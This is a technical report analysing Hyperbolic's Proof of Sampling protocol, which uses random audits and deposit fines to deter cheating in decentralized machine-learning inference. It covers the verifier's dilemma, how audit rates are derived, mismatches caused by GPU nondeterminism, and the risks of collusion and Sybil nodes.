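# Proof of Sampling: Hyperbolic's protocol for checking decentralized computation by random audit

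## The problem the protocol addresses and where it came from

Proof of Sampling (PoSP) is a protocol for checking work that strangers' computers do for pay. The network repeats a small random share of the jobs on other machines, compares the answers, and fines any machine whose answer turns out to be wrong. If the fine is large enough given the share of jobs repeated, cheating loses money on average, so a participant who cares only about money does the work honestly. Zhang and Wang (2024) set out the protocol in *Proof of Sampling* and applied it to inference, which means running a trained machine-learning model on an input to get an output. They call this application spML.

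The motivating example is a user who asks a network to analyse a complex governance issue with Llama2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The job goes to a node, a computer in the network, such as a graphics server whose owner rents it out overnight. The owner could instead run Llama2-13B, which has less than a fifth of the parameters and needs far less computing. The owner could then bill for the large model and keep the difference.

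The user can't easily tell from the text which model wrote it. The smaller model also writes fluent and mostly sensible prose, and a user who needs help analyzing the issue may not be able to reliably tell a good analysis from a slightly worse one. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that customers of an established company such as OpenAI can rely on its reputation, but an anonymous node has no reputation to lose.

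The same problem arises with models newer than Llama 2. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider replacing Llama-3.1-405B with the 70B version, or with a copy of the large model whose weights have lower numerical precision. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that pressure to answer quickly also favours the smaller model. Detecting a substitution from the text alone is hard. A provider can substitute on only a fraction of requests, which, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, no single response can reveal. Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways, so unusual text proves little. With 200 requests and a tenth of them substituted, rival tests that allowed for those honest differences had no power to detect the substitution. Any test of this sort works on many responses together, so at best it can reveal a pattern of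 substitution, but it cannot tell the user which model wrote a particular answer.

Running the job again would check the result, but users rent machines to run Llama2-70B because they don't have the hardware themselves. A network that runs every job twice doubles its costs and probably loses its price advantage. The two machines may also be colluding. In *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen studied volunteer projects that handed out two copies of every task and accepted any answers that matched. Someone who holds both copies can return the same wrong answer twice. In a computation of N tasks, a cheat who controls 1/√N of the participants can expect to get at least one false result accepted. For a million tasks, that is one participant in a thousand.

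Hyperbolic, the San Francisco company behind PoSP, buys unused time on graphics processors from data centres and private owners and sells it to AI developers, as McGrath reported in *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round* (2024). Jasper Zhang and Yuchen Jin founded it in 2022, and by December 2024 it had raised $20 million.

### Fines and ticket inspectors

Hyperbolic (2024) introduced the protocol to the public using the example of a bus ride in Zurich. A ticket costs CHF 2.80, the penalty for a first offence is CHF 102.80, and the company assumes that inspectors check one journey in ten. A passenger who never buys a ticket then pays an average penalty of CHF 10.28 per ride, nearly four times the fare. Even if inspectors checked only one journey in 36, fare-dodging would still cost slightly more than the ticket on average.

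Hyperbolic later retold the story with a train, but with numbers that don't deter cheating. The fare is $10, the fine is $100, and conductors again check one ticket in ten, so the expected fine is exactly $10. A passenger who thinks only in averages is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare. Hyperbolic presents this as removing "any incentive for a rider to act dishonestly", which is true only in the narrowest sense, because the rider has no incentive to be honest either. The expected fine deters cheating only if it is larger than the fare. A $101 fine would be enough on paper, but an operator would want a wider margin because real estimates of costs and check rates are never exact.

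A network of anonymous machines can't send a bill afterward, as a transport company can to a passenger's home, so each node puts down a deposit before it receives work. A node might deposit $500, for instance, to be eligible for jobs that pay a few cents. If the network proves that the node returned a false result, it takes a fine out of the deposit. This is called slashing. A $150 fine would leave the node with $350. To compare answers efficiently, nodes use a hash, a short string that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. Two servers that produce the same thousand-word answer get the same string, but if one answer has an extra comma, the strings will almost certainly differ.

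The bus comparison makes checking look easier than it is in PoSP. A bus inspector draws a salary and can check a ticket at a glance. In PoSP the inspector is another node, called a validator, which has to repeat the whole computation and has an incentive to avoid doing so.

### The verifier's dilemma

The rest of this report uses four terms from game theory. A strategy is dominant if it gives a participant the best outcome whatever the others do. At Zurich prices, buying a ticket is dominant, because the expected penalty for riding without one doesn't depend on what other passengers do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It is pure if each participant settles on a single action, as when every driver in a country keeps to the right. It is mixed if some participants choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors,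 the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each shape a one-in-three chance.

If checkers earn money only by catching cheats, they lose money by checking when nobody cheats. They therefore stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable. Writers on blockchains call this the verifier's dilemma, a name that Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, trace to a 2015 paper by Loi Luu and colleagues. Mamageishvili and Felten studied optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from a blockchain and post the results there. The results stand unless someone challenges them in time.

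Their simplest game has two players. An asserter states a result, true or false, and a checker decides whether to check it. Let C be the cost of checking, S the deposit that the asserter forfeits to the checker if caught, L the checker's loss when a false result slips through, and U the asserter's gain in that case. (Their paper writes R for S.)

| | Result is false | Result is true |
|---|---|---|
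| Checker checks | checker gets S − C, asserter gets −S | checker gets −C, asserter gets 0 |
| Checker does not check | checker gets −L, asserter gets U | both get 0 |

The game in the table has no pure equilibrium. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always does better by switching. If the checker checks and the result is false, the asserter would do better by telling the truth. If the result is true, the checker would do better by not checking and saving C. Once the checker stops checking, the asserter does better by lying and collecting U. The checker then does better by checking again, as long as C is less than S + L.

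In the remaining equilibrium, each side randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Checking costs C and improves the checker's position by S + L if the result is false, so the asserter lies with probability C/(S + L). By the same reasoning, the checker checks with probability U/(S + U). Some fraud and some failure to check therefore always remain. Raising S makes fraud rarer, but it also makes checking rarer because the checker has less reason to look. Adding checkers can increase fraud because they share the reward and rely on one another. In Mamageishvili and Felten's numerical example, the rate of false claims rises from about 0.9 per million with one checker to 5.3 per million with twelve.

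Zhang and Wang call the probability of undetected cheating "non-negligible" and build their case for PoSP on it. Mamageishvili and Felten's paper gives a less alarming example. With a checking cost of $1, an asserter's deposit of $1 million, a checker's deposit of $100,000 and $1 billion to steal, a false claim gets through unnoticed about once in a billion rounds. Because a billion dollars is at risk each time, the expected loss is still around 90 cents a round, nearly as much as a check costs. The rate of lying depends entirely on the ratio of C to S + L. If S + L is only a hundred times C, one result in a hundred is false, and in their worked example for inference, Zhang and Wang assume a fine of 150 times the cost of a job. I would take the dilemma seriously at that scale and worry less where deposits are enormous.

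Other work from the same period reached similar conclusions. *opML* (2024), which proposes optimistic verification for machine learning, derives a cheating rate of the same form for its own validators. Daji Landis, in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), counts a mechanism as secure only if the intended behaviour is its only pure equilibrium, and finds that optimistic rollups do not meet this standard. *It Takes Two* (2024) states the dilemma as an impossibility theorem. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", an honest proof always gets "success", and honest checking takes effort, then no mechanism has a pure equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest. As the chance of cheating shrinks towards zero, any finite reward for catching a cheat becomes worth less than the effort of checking.

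Mamageishvili and Felten give one way out in the second half of their paper. Each validator must occasionally post a short message on the blockchain, and when it must post depends on the result of the computation. A validator that skips the work cannot know when to post and risks its deposit. If validators must post often enough, they all check every time, which restores the pure equilibrium. Zhang and Wang object that every node then repeats all the work, which rollups are meant to avoid.

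PoSP instead chooses which jobs to audit at random and pays validators for each audit whether or not they find anything wrong, so their income does not depend on catching cheats. A validator must also return its own answer to the job without having seen the asserter's, and if it skipped the work it would have to guess a page of model output. The theorem in *It Takes Two* therefore does not apply to PoSP, because it covers verifiers who only have to say yes or no and can always report "success" without checking.

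### Earlier random-audit schemes

Paying strangers to compute and auditing them at random is considerably older than blockchains. In *Distributed Computing with Payout* (2001), Golle and Stubblebine designed a scheme for participants motivated by money, combining rules for assigning, verifying and paying for tasks. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), Golle and Mironov also addressed the threat of people claiming credit for work they had not done.

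Szajda and colleagues describe a scheme by Golle and Stubblebine that hands out each task in a random number of copies. A share 1 − c of the tasks goes out in one copy, (1 − c)c in two, (1 − c)c² in three, and so on. A participant who holds one copy cannot tell whether another exists. The chance of detecting a small-scale cheat is at least 1 − (1 − c)², and the average number of copies per task is 1/(1 − c). A 50% chance of detection therefore requires about 1.41 copies per task, compared with 2 for plain duplication. At 75%, the scheme also requires 2 copies, so it no longer saves any work.

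Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, come much closer to PoSP. They had real cheating to think about. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of alien life on volunteers' computers, rewarded its users with nothing more than points on a leaderboard, and somebody still released a modified program that did no computation and sent in bogus results. In their model a "boss" hands out jobs to contractors and rechecks a random share of them. Write p for that share, R for the reward and S for the fine. A contractor who sends in rubbish, at no cost to itself, earns (1 − p)R − pS on average, and this is zero or less when

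S/R ≥ (1 − p)/p.

If the boss checks one job in ten, the fine must be at least nine times the reward, rising to 99 times if the boss checks one in a hundred. Fewer checks save the boss work but require a larger fine, which excludes poorer contractors because the boss hires only those with enough credit to pay it. Zhang and Wang's rule for the audit rate involves the same tradeoff, with an extra term for the share of nodes that a cheater controls.

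The 2008 paper also contains much of the remaining machinery. Jobs that involve randomness come with a shared random seed, so that an honest recheck gives the same output. Contractors hash their intermediate steps, which stops them from guessing a likely answer or using a method that takes less computation. Belenkiy and colleagues also analyzed a game in which the boss gives one job to two contractors and rechecks it only if they disagree. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone cheats, and they remove the second by paying a bounty to a contractor who exposes another. Any scheme in which nodes check other nodes, including PoSP, faces the risk that everyone cheats.

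Zhang and Wang's May 2024 paper cites neither Golle and Stubblebine nor Belenkiy and colleagues. Compared with that older work, PoSP's contribution is narrower than its launch suggested. It removes the trusted boss by drawing validators from the same untrusted pool as the asserters and settling disputes by a vote of the nodes, and it adapts the scheme to model inference.

### The paper and its versions

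The first version of the paper went online on 1 May 2024. Eight days later Hyperbolic announced PoSP as "the first practical solution" to verification in decentralized AI, and credited research partners at UC Berkeley and Columbia. The second version, dated 13 May, has two authors, Yue Zhang of Hyperbolic Labs and Shouqiao Wang of both Hyperbolic Labs and Columbia. The third, dated 30 May 2025, added Tan, Liu, Moallemi and Popa as authors.

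The abstract's claim about the protocol changed from a "unique Nash Equilibrium in pure strategies" in the second version (May 2024) to "a pure strategy Nash Equilibrium" in the third, a year later. The later claim is weaker because it does not rule out other equilibria in which nodes cheat.

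## Running a round and setting the audit rate and the fine

A round of PoSP begins when the network picks a node at random to be the asserter. Zhang and Wang write its job as f(x), where f might be Llama2-70B and x a user's question, and they assume that every node knows both. The asserter computes f(x) and submits the result. With probability 1 − p there is no audit, and the asserter collects a reward, R_A. With probability p the network picks n validators at random, and each of them independently computes f(x) and submits its result.

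If all the results match, the network accepts them, the asserter gets R_A, and the validators share a second reward, R_V, equally. If any result differs, an arbitration procedure decides which nodes were honest. An honest asserter still gets R_A, the honest validators split R_V, and every dishonest node loses S from its deposit. For example, if one of three validators skipped the work, it loses S and the other two get R_V/2 each instead of R_V/3.

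In spML, the version for machine-learning models, there is only one validator, both servers earn the same reward R, and the user does much of the organising:

1. The user signs an input, sends it to a randomly chosen server A, and pays a base fee u, which the protocol destroys.
2. A sends back the output and its hash, with a signature.
3. With probability p the protocol picks a second server, B. Otherwise A gets R and the round ends.
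4. If there is an audit, the user sends the same signed input to B.
5. B sends back its own output and hash, also signed.
6. The user compares the two hashes. If they match, A and B get R each, and the user gets back a fraction d of the base fee.
7. If they differ, the user broadcasts both hashes to the network, and both servers broadcast the input they received.
8. All the nodes vote on who was dishonest, and a verdict needs two-thirds of them. A dishonest server loses S and the honest one gets R. The user recovers what the job cost and receives S/3 on top. A dishonest user loses a separate fine.

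The audit depends on the user contacting B, and the discount in step 6 gives the user a reason to do so. Step 7 protects the servers from a user who sends A and B slightly different questions and blames one of them for the mismatch. A user might be tempted to do this because, with a fine S of 150 times the cost of a job, S/3 is 50 times that cost. The user's signatures on the two inputs would prove that the questions differed.

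### What the servers must not know

A has to commit to its output in step 2, before the draw in step 3 determines whether there will be an audit. If A could tell in advance which jobs the protocol would audit, it would do those honestly, cheat on the rest and never pay a fine.

A must not know who B is either. If A knew that its owner also ran B, it could cheat safely. A could also bribe B. In Zhang and Wang's worked example, a server that gets caught loses 151.2 times the cost of a job, counting the reward it forgoes, while B's profit for an honest audit is only 0.2 times that cost. A could therefore offer B many times its normal profit to return the same false answer, and both would come out ahead. The bribe would still be worth offering after A had submitted its result, so a careful implementation hides B's identity from A until B has answered. In the general protocol, the validators learn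 one another's identities as soon as the network picks them, which leaves some time for a deal.

B must not see A's answer, because B could then copy it and collect R without running the model. Worse, the audit would confirm whatever A had sent. Hyperbolic's *spML Breakdown* (2024) calls this free-riding. To prevent it, both servers send their results separately to the user. In the general version that Hyperbolic announced, nodes submit cryptographic commitments, which fix an answer without revealing it. A bare hash is not enough if other nodes can see it, since a lazy validator could copy the hash. Each node has to mix its identity and a secret random number into the data before hashing, and reveal them only after everyone has committed.

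### Why a validator does the work

An honest validator earns its share of R_V and pays C, the cost of computing the job. A validator that makes up an answer loses S, whether or not the asserter was honest, because the answer won't match and arbitration will find it false. Zhang and Wang conclude that honesty is a validator's dominant strategy if R_V/n − C > −S, meaning that working is better than paying the fine. This condition can hold even when validators lose money by working. Three validators sharing 1.2C, for example, would lose 0.6C each. That is still better than paying the fine, but it gives them reason to leave the network, so an operator also needs R_V/n to be larger than C. In the worked example, spML meets this requirement by paying B the full 1.2C.

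The impossibility theorem from *It Takes Two* seems to contradict this result. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of the same theorem. Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which everybody is honest, and a verifier can report only "success" or "fail". Since everybody else is honest, the verifier will report "success" if it does the work. If it reports "success" without doing the work, it gets the same payment and saves the cost. The verifier therefore prefers to skip the work, which contradicts the assumption that honesty was an equilibrium.

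This argument doesn't apply to PoSP because B has to submit the model's actual output, which B can't work out just from knowing that A is honest. Paying for a match would not be enough by itself, because a validator that only had to agree with an honest asserter's "success" could do so without running the model.

The escape depends on the answer being hard to guess. A validator that guesses correctly with probability q earns qR − (1 − q)S on average, compared with R − C for doing the job. Guessing pays better if q is greater than 1 − C/(R + S). With a reward of 1.2C, the validator must guess right more than 99.3% of the time if the fine is 150C, but only about 58% of the time if the fine is 1.2C. If a spam filter labels nine in ten messages as harmless, a validator that always guesses "harmless" is right 90% of the time, so guessing would pay better than doing the job with the smaller fine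 but not with the larger one.

It also establishes less than the "unique" equilibrium in the May 2024 paper. Two servers that secretly run Llama2-13B with the same random seed would also produce matching hashes. Zhang and Wang rule this out by assuming that results from servers that aren't colluding match only if both are honest.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list PoSP alongside optimistic machine learning as a scheme with a mixed equilibrium, though their theorem doesn't support this. Their own solution resembles PoSP's. They study model training, where a prover works through many stages and verifiers repeat a random sample of them. The prover runs some stages with one of two alternative random seeds, and a verifier earns a bonus for correctly reporting which one. A lazy verifier would have to guess, and each wrong report costs it twice the bonus. The scheme combines these small fines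 with much more checking. In their experiments, each of five verifiers repeated 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% of the training time per verifier, or about 30% in total.

### The minimum audit rate

The asserter's incentive is harder to secure, because most of its work goes unchecked. Let r be the share of nodes that a cheater controls, U1 the most it can gain from a false result when there is no audit, and U2 the most it can gain when there is an audit but all n validators are its accomplices. Theorem 1 in Zhang and Wang states that honesty is the asserter's dominant strategy if and only if

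R_A + pS − (1 − p)U1 − C + (1 − rⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ)pC > prⁿ(U2 + S − R_V).

The left-hand side adds the profit from honest work, R_A − C, to the fine weighted by the audit rate, then subtracts what the cheater gains from unaudited lies. The right-hand side corrects for audits in which every validator is an accomplice, which happens with probability rⁿ. The long term containing pC covers audits in which only some validators are accomplices. The other validators will expose the fraud anyway, so the accomplices do best to compute the right answer, at a cost of C, and help expose their own asserter.

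That term disappears when there is only one validator. In spML, both servers earn R. Suppose a cheater spends nothing on a false answer and gains only its fee, so U1 = R and U2 = 2R. The table shows the combined income of A and any accomplice.

| Event | Probability | A is honest | A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1 − p | R − C | R |
| Audit by an outsider | p(1 − r) | R − C | −S |
| Audit by an accomplice | pr | 2R − C | 2R |

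The honest figure in the last row is 2R − C because the accomplice copies A's answer and avoids computing it again. Honesty costs C in every row, and it brings an advantage only when an outsider carries out the audit, where it earns R and avoids S. A therefore does better by being honest if p(1 − r)(R + S) > C, which gives Proposition 1:

p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

The proof of Theorem 1 in the paper's appendix contains a slip. The sum subtracts C from a caught cheater's payoff even when no validator is an accomplice, although nobody on the cheater's side has computed anything in that case. The theorem follows only if that C is removed. Otherwise the denominator in Proposition 1 would contain R + S + C, and the threshold would be slightly too low.

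Zhang and Wang set R = 1.2C, S = 150C and r = 10%. The audit rate must then exceed 1/(0.9 × 151.2), or about 0.735%. (The misprinted sum would give 0.730%.) The fine has by far the largest effect on this number. With the same reward and the same 10% cheater, the minimum rates are:

| Fine | Minimum audit rate | False answers per fine, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2C | 46% | 2.4 |
| 10C | 9.9% | 11 |
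| 150C | 0.735% | 151 |
| 1000C | 0.11% | 1,001 |

The last column shows how a low audit rate affects users. At the minimum rate with a fine of 150C, a server that cheats on every job gives out about 151 false answers for each fine it pays. It saves 151C and loses 151.2C in the fine and forgone reward, so it gains nothing by cheating, but users still receive the false answers. Zhao and colleagues criticise PoSP for this low rate of detection and for the large deposits it requires, and both objections are fair. The scheme is meant to deter servers that weigh the expected gains and losses of cheating, and it is slow to catch any that cheat regardless.

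The cheater's share of the network, r, matters less in the formula. If r rises from 10% to 50%, the minimum audit rate at a fine of 150C rises only to 1.32%. But somebody who controls half of the nodes can block any two-thirds vote, and Proposition 1 assumes that a caught cheater pays the fine.

Adding validators to each audit doesn't help much at these values. With two validators who each earn R, the minimum audit rate for a 10% cheater falls from 0.735% to 0.667%, but each audit repeats the job twice, so the extra computation rises to 1.33%.

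The formula requires a slightly higher audit rate than the case that motivated it needs, because a server that substitutes Llama2-13B for Llama2-70B still has to pay to run the smaller model. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the server saves about 0.81C, and an audit rate of 0.6% would deter it. An operator would be unwise to lower the rate that far, because the required rate rises in proportion to C and the operator doesn't know the server's exact costs.

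### When a false answer is worth more than the fee

Proposition 1 assumes that the cheater wants only to save computing costs. Suppose a job costs one cent, so that the fine is $1.50, and a false answer is worth $10 to the server's owner, perhaps because it would tip a vote or a trade. U1 is then 1000C, and U2 is 1001.2C with the accomplice's reward. Theorem 1 becomes

1.2 + 150p − 1000(1 − p) − 1 > 0.1p(1001.2 + 150 − 1.2),

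which simplifies to 1035p > 999.8. The network would have to audit about 97% of its jobs.

A larger fine could bring the audit rate back down to 0.735%, but it would have to be about 150,000C, or $1,500 for a one-cent job. Once a false answer is worth more than 1352C, or $13.52 here, even auditing every job with one validator won't deter a cheater with 10% of the nodes, because the cheater's own nodes perform one audit in ten. The operator then needs a larger fine or more validators per audit.

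Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty in training. Against saboteurs with outside motives, they rely on detection instead of deterrence. If a single verifier checks 50 of 1,000 stages, a prover who corrupts more than 184 of them has at most a 1% chance of passing. They hope that a few corrupted stages won't do much harm to the finished model. That hope doesn't carry over to inference, where one false answer may be all the attacker wants.

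An operator therefore has to estimate what a false answer could be worth before setting p and S. For chat or image generation, a cheater may well gain nothing beyond the fee. For jobs that decide loans, trades or votes, a cheater could gain much more, so 0.735% is too low. If the network can't distinguish between these jobs, the operator has to set p and S for the ones where a false answer is worth the most.

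### One deposit and many jobs

The derivation also assumes that a caught server pays S every time, but a server can pay only what it has deposited. Suppose a server with a single deposit of 150C cheats on 1,000 jobs before any audit result arrives, saving 1,000C. At the minimum audit rate, outsiders would check between six and seven of those jobs on average. If the server could pay every fine, it would lose about 1,000C in fines and rewards and gain nothing. But it loses only its deposit and about 8C in rewards, so it comes out about 840C ahead.

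The problem starts well below 1,000 jobs. With 100 jobs outstanding, the server has a 49% chance of losing its deposit. Its expected loss is about 74C, which is less than the 100C it saves.

Slow settlement makes this worse. In spML the user can compare hashes as soon as B answers, but the network posts balances to the blockchain only after set periods. If fines also take effect only then, a server can keep cheating on a deposit it has already forfeited. The simplest remedy is to lock S separately for each job until the time for an audit has passed, and to refuse new jobs to a server whose unlocked deposit is smaller than S. Servers must also be unable to withdraw their deposits while jobs are outstanding. Locking a deposit for every job limits how large the fine can be in practice. Zhao and colleagues note that if anyone could deposit an infinite amount, an infinite penalty would make the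 problem trivial.

### What the 0.735% leaves out

Zhang and Wang's figure of 0.735% for additional computation is correct as a count of repeated jobs, but the operator's costs are higher. B receives 1.2C for each audit, so validators' pay averages 0.88% of C per job. The user's discount is a further cost, which would be 0.37% of C per job if the base fee were C and the discount were half of it.

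Locked deposits can cost more than either. If servers could otherwise earn 10% a year on their money, locking 150C costs them 4.1% of C for each day a job remains unsettled, and they will want higher rewards to compensate. With daily settlement, the paper's fine of 150C is too large. Validators' pay and lost interest total 5.0% of C per job, whereas a fine of 69C with an audit rate of 1.6% would reduce the total to 3.8%. If jobs settle within an hour, the lost interest falls to 0.17% of C, and a fine larger than 150C would reduce the total. Whoever sets the fine therefore needs to know first how quickly jobs will settle.

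Arbitration is the hardest cost to estimate. Zhang and Wang expect voters to need only hash comparisons in most cases, and they expect no disputes among rational nodes. But voters can't tell from two different hashes which server was right, so somebody has to run the job again. If every node in a network of 1,000 reran it before voting, a single dispute would cost 1000C. One dispute in every 100,000 jobs would then add 1% of C per job, which is more than the audits cost.

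## Checking whether the assumptions hold in a real network

Proposition 1, the rule for the minimum audit rate, assumes that every mismatch between two answers means somebody cheated. That assumption fails when honest servers produce different outputs, as they often do on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs).

### Why honest servers disagree

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the type of GPU, the software version and how many other requests it is processing.

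A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token before adding one. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) explains that even if the server always picks the token with the top score, which is called greedy decoding, a rounding difference can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. The rest of the answer then follows from a different token. One server might write "the council should" where another writes "the council could", and the hashes no longer match.

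A server often gives different answers to the same question. Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, sent the same questions twice to the same server process, which ran vLLM, a program for serving language models. Only 32.0% of the answers were identical. Most of the differences came from batching, where the server processes together whatever requests arrive together. The server reproduced every text when it handled one request at a time, but this leaves much of a GPU idle. Although 91.7% of the answers got the same mark for correctness both times, a hash comparison can't distinguish a harmless change in the text from fraud.

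Let f be the share of audits in which two honest servers disagree, and suppose that arbitration fines an honest asserter each time. With a vote on exact matches this is quite likely, because honest voters who rerun the job will disagree with one another too. Honesty then pays better than cheating only if

p(1 − r)(1 − f)(R + S) > C,

so the minimum audit rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At that rate, false fines cost an honest server fC/(1 − f) per job on average. Its profit falls from R − C to R − C/(1 − f), which is positive only if f is below 1 − C/R. With a reward of 1.2C the limit is one in six. At the 68% that Ronan's test implies, an honest server would lose about 1.9C on every job. A different fine wouldn't help, because a larger one allows fewer audits but makes each false fine cost more.

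The limit on f is much stricter for validators, because every answer they give is compared. If arbitration fines them for false mismatches too, they earn R − C − f(R + S) per audit on average. With a fine of 150C, they lose money once f exceeds 0.13%. A fine of 10C would raise the limit to 1.8%, but the network would then have to audit about a tenth of its jobs.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, reach a limit for their own design that looks far less forgiving than one in six. Their network holds back a worker's earnings for about a week, and the worker forfeits all of them if an audit finds cheating. A workable audit rate exists only if

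f/d ≤ ε/γ,

where d is the chance that an audit recognises a cheat, ε is the share of income that honest workers will tolerate losing to false accusations, and γ is the gain from cheating as a share of the payment. With d = 0.9, ε = 1% and γ = 1, f must not exceed 0.9%. At f = 1% no audit rate works.

Nearly all of the gap comes from ε. The one-in-six limit allows an honest server to lose all its profit, a sixth of its income, before its owner leaves the network. If PoSP's asserters also tolerated losing only 1% of their income, their limit would be 1.2%. An operator should aim for the stricter limit, since few owners will keep a machine in a network that earns them no profit.

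### Exact arithmetic or a tolerant comparison

Zhang and Wang propose to prevent the disagreement by having servers use fixed-point arithmetic, which works on whole numbers and gives the same sum in any order, and software that imitates floating-point hardware exactly. Both servers would also get the same random seed. The May 2024 paper doesn't estimate how much this would slow inference, and its 0.735% overhead figure excludes the slowdown.

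*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that makes GPU computations repeat exactly. It keeps the same driver and software versions and uses rewritten routines that always add numbers in the same order, at 95–98% of the speed of the standard routines. In 10,000 runs over a set of 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, every hash matched. About 2,300 honest audits without a mismatch are enough to show with 95% confidence that f is below the 0.13% that validators can tolerate, so this is good evidence for that setup.

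Exact agreement doesn't carry over to mixed hardware. None of the hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100, so EigenAI allows only one type of GPU per deployment. The hashes covered the model's internal scores as well as the text, so many of the answers may still have read the same. Ronan got three newer GPU types to agree exactly by using a vLLM mode that removes the effect of batching, but a fourth type matched none of them.

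A network with many kinds of GPU could draw each validator from machines of the asserter's type, but these smaller pools would be easier to dominate. If a cheater has 10% of all nodes, and they are all of a type that makes up a fifth of the network, the cheater holds half of that pool. The minimum audit rate for the pool is 1.32%, compared with 0.735% when validators are drawn from the whole network.

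The alternative is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model instead of the finished text. Once every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A checker runs the question and the server's answer through the model together and compares the resulting values with the record. It accepts the answer if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale and the remaining differences are small on average.

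The check is fast because the checker reads a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC on untrusted machines while training a model, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. That project also checked batches at random and penalised invalid ones, much as PoSP would.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never rejected an honest answer, even across different GPUs. But they chose its error limits after studying the errors in those tests, so an operator should measure f again on its own machines. A tolerant check may also miss small shortcuts. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), storing the model's working memory in a smaller 8-bit format changed graded answers only about twice as often as reordering the same requests did.

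A cheater can also exploit the low-compute check by having a small model write the answer, running the large model over the text once, and submitting the large model's values. *INTELLECT-2* also checks how the server sampled its tokens, which makes this harder.

Tolerant checking would also remove one of PoSP's protections. A PoSP validator has to produce its own answer without seeing the asserter's, but a TOPLOC checker needs the asserter's answer to begin. If the checker only has to report "pass" or "fail", the impossibility theorem from *It Takes Two* applies again. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by requiring each checker to submit values from randomly chosen points inside the model, which it can't supply without running the model. Checkers also commit to their values before revealing them.

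A VeriLLM check takes about 1% of the computation used for the original job. That figure comes from a formula that equates this percentage with the prompt's share of all tokens, so the figure holds only for short prompts with long answers. The same formula gives 83% for a 1,000-token document summarised in 200 tokens. Where a check does take 1%, a network could check every job with little more computation than the 0.735% that PoSP uses to repeat a few.

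### When wrong answers match

PoSP also assumes that wrong answers never match unless the servers are colluding. Exact arithmetic makes this assumption less likely to hold. Owners short of memory might independently download the same popular compressed copy of Llama2-70B, and their answers would then match exactly.

Suppose that a share q of the nodes runs Llama2-13B instead, which saves about 0.81C per job, and that arbitration always identifies the right answer. A server that joins them pays the fine only when the validator is honest, so it loses p(1 − q)(R + S) on average. At the audit rate of 0.735%, this loss is 1.11C × (1 − q), which is less than the saving once q exceeds 27%. Above that threshold cheating is profitable, and each server that switches makes it safer for the others. Doubling the audit rate raises the threshold to 63%. If every node runs the small model, no audit rate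 deters cheating, because audits never find a mismatch.

A vote makes this worse, because an honest server pays the fine if more than two-thirds of the nodes run the small model and vote for the answer that matches their own. In a network where everyone else cheats, an honest server would lose about 0.91C per job, so a cheating server has no incentive to switch back to honesty. Universal cheating is therefore a second pure Nash equilibrium, and the honest equilibrium is unique only under the May 2024 paper's assumptions, which exclude this case.

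The problem wouldn't appear in the network's own records, which would show no mismatches, so the operator needs some answers from a machine it controls. Lin and Zhang give new workers questions with known answers, but a worker could pass and change models the next day. The tests have to continue and look like ordinary jobs. If a trusted machine rechecks about 0.66% of all jobs, the fine of 150C deters cheating whatever the other nodes do. The network then no longer needs untrusted validators, but its users have to trust whoever runs that machine.

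### Who draws, who recomputes and who owns the nodes

Zhang and Wang leave the random draw to "the protocol" without specifying how it works. If a company's server makes the draw, the company can exempt its friends from audits. Lin and Zhang describe a draw that outsiders can check. Each job agreement names a future public random number, which appears only after the deadline for recording the result. Anyone can then hash that number together with the job's receipt, and the network audits the job if the hash falls below a set threshold.

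A small random committee can rerun a disputed job with less computation than the whole network would use, but dishonest owners may control a majority of its members. If they hold 20% of the nodes, they will have a majority on about 6% of five-member committees, but on fewer than one in a thousand committees of 25. Wang and colleagues allow one appeal to a newly drawn committee, and argue that the possibility of an appeal is enough to keep the first committee honest as long as most checkers in the whole network are honest.

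Both the draw and the committee depend on r, the share of nodes that one cheater controls, and nobody can observe r directly in an open network. Suppose the network has 1,000 nodes, each with a deposit of $1.50, which is the fine for a one-cent job in the paper's example. Someone could register another 1,000 nodes for $1,500, run them all on a few GPUs, and get the money back later. Weighting the draw by deposit size doesn't help, because the cheater would still hold half of all deposits for only $1,500. The operator has to demand much larger deposits or verify that each node has its own hardware.

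Lin and Zhang instead audit newcomers heavily. With their example settings, a worker's first two jobs are always audited, the tenth has a 22% chance of an audit, and the hundredth about 2%. This discourages people from repeatedly returning under new names to cheat, but it doesn't address the case where one owner supplies both workers and auditors, which their model assumes doesn't happen.

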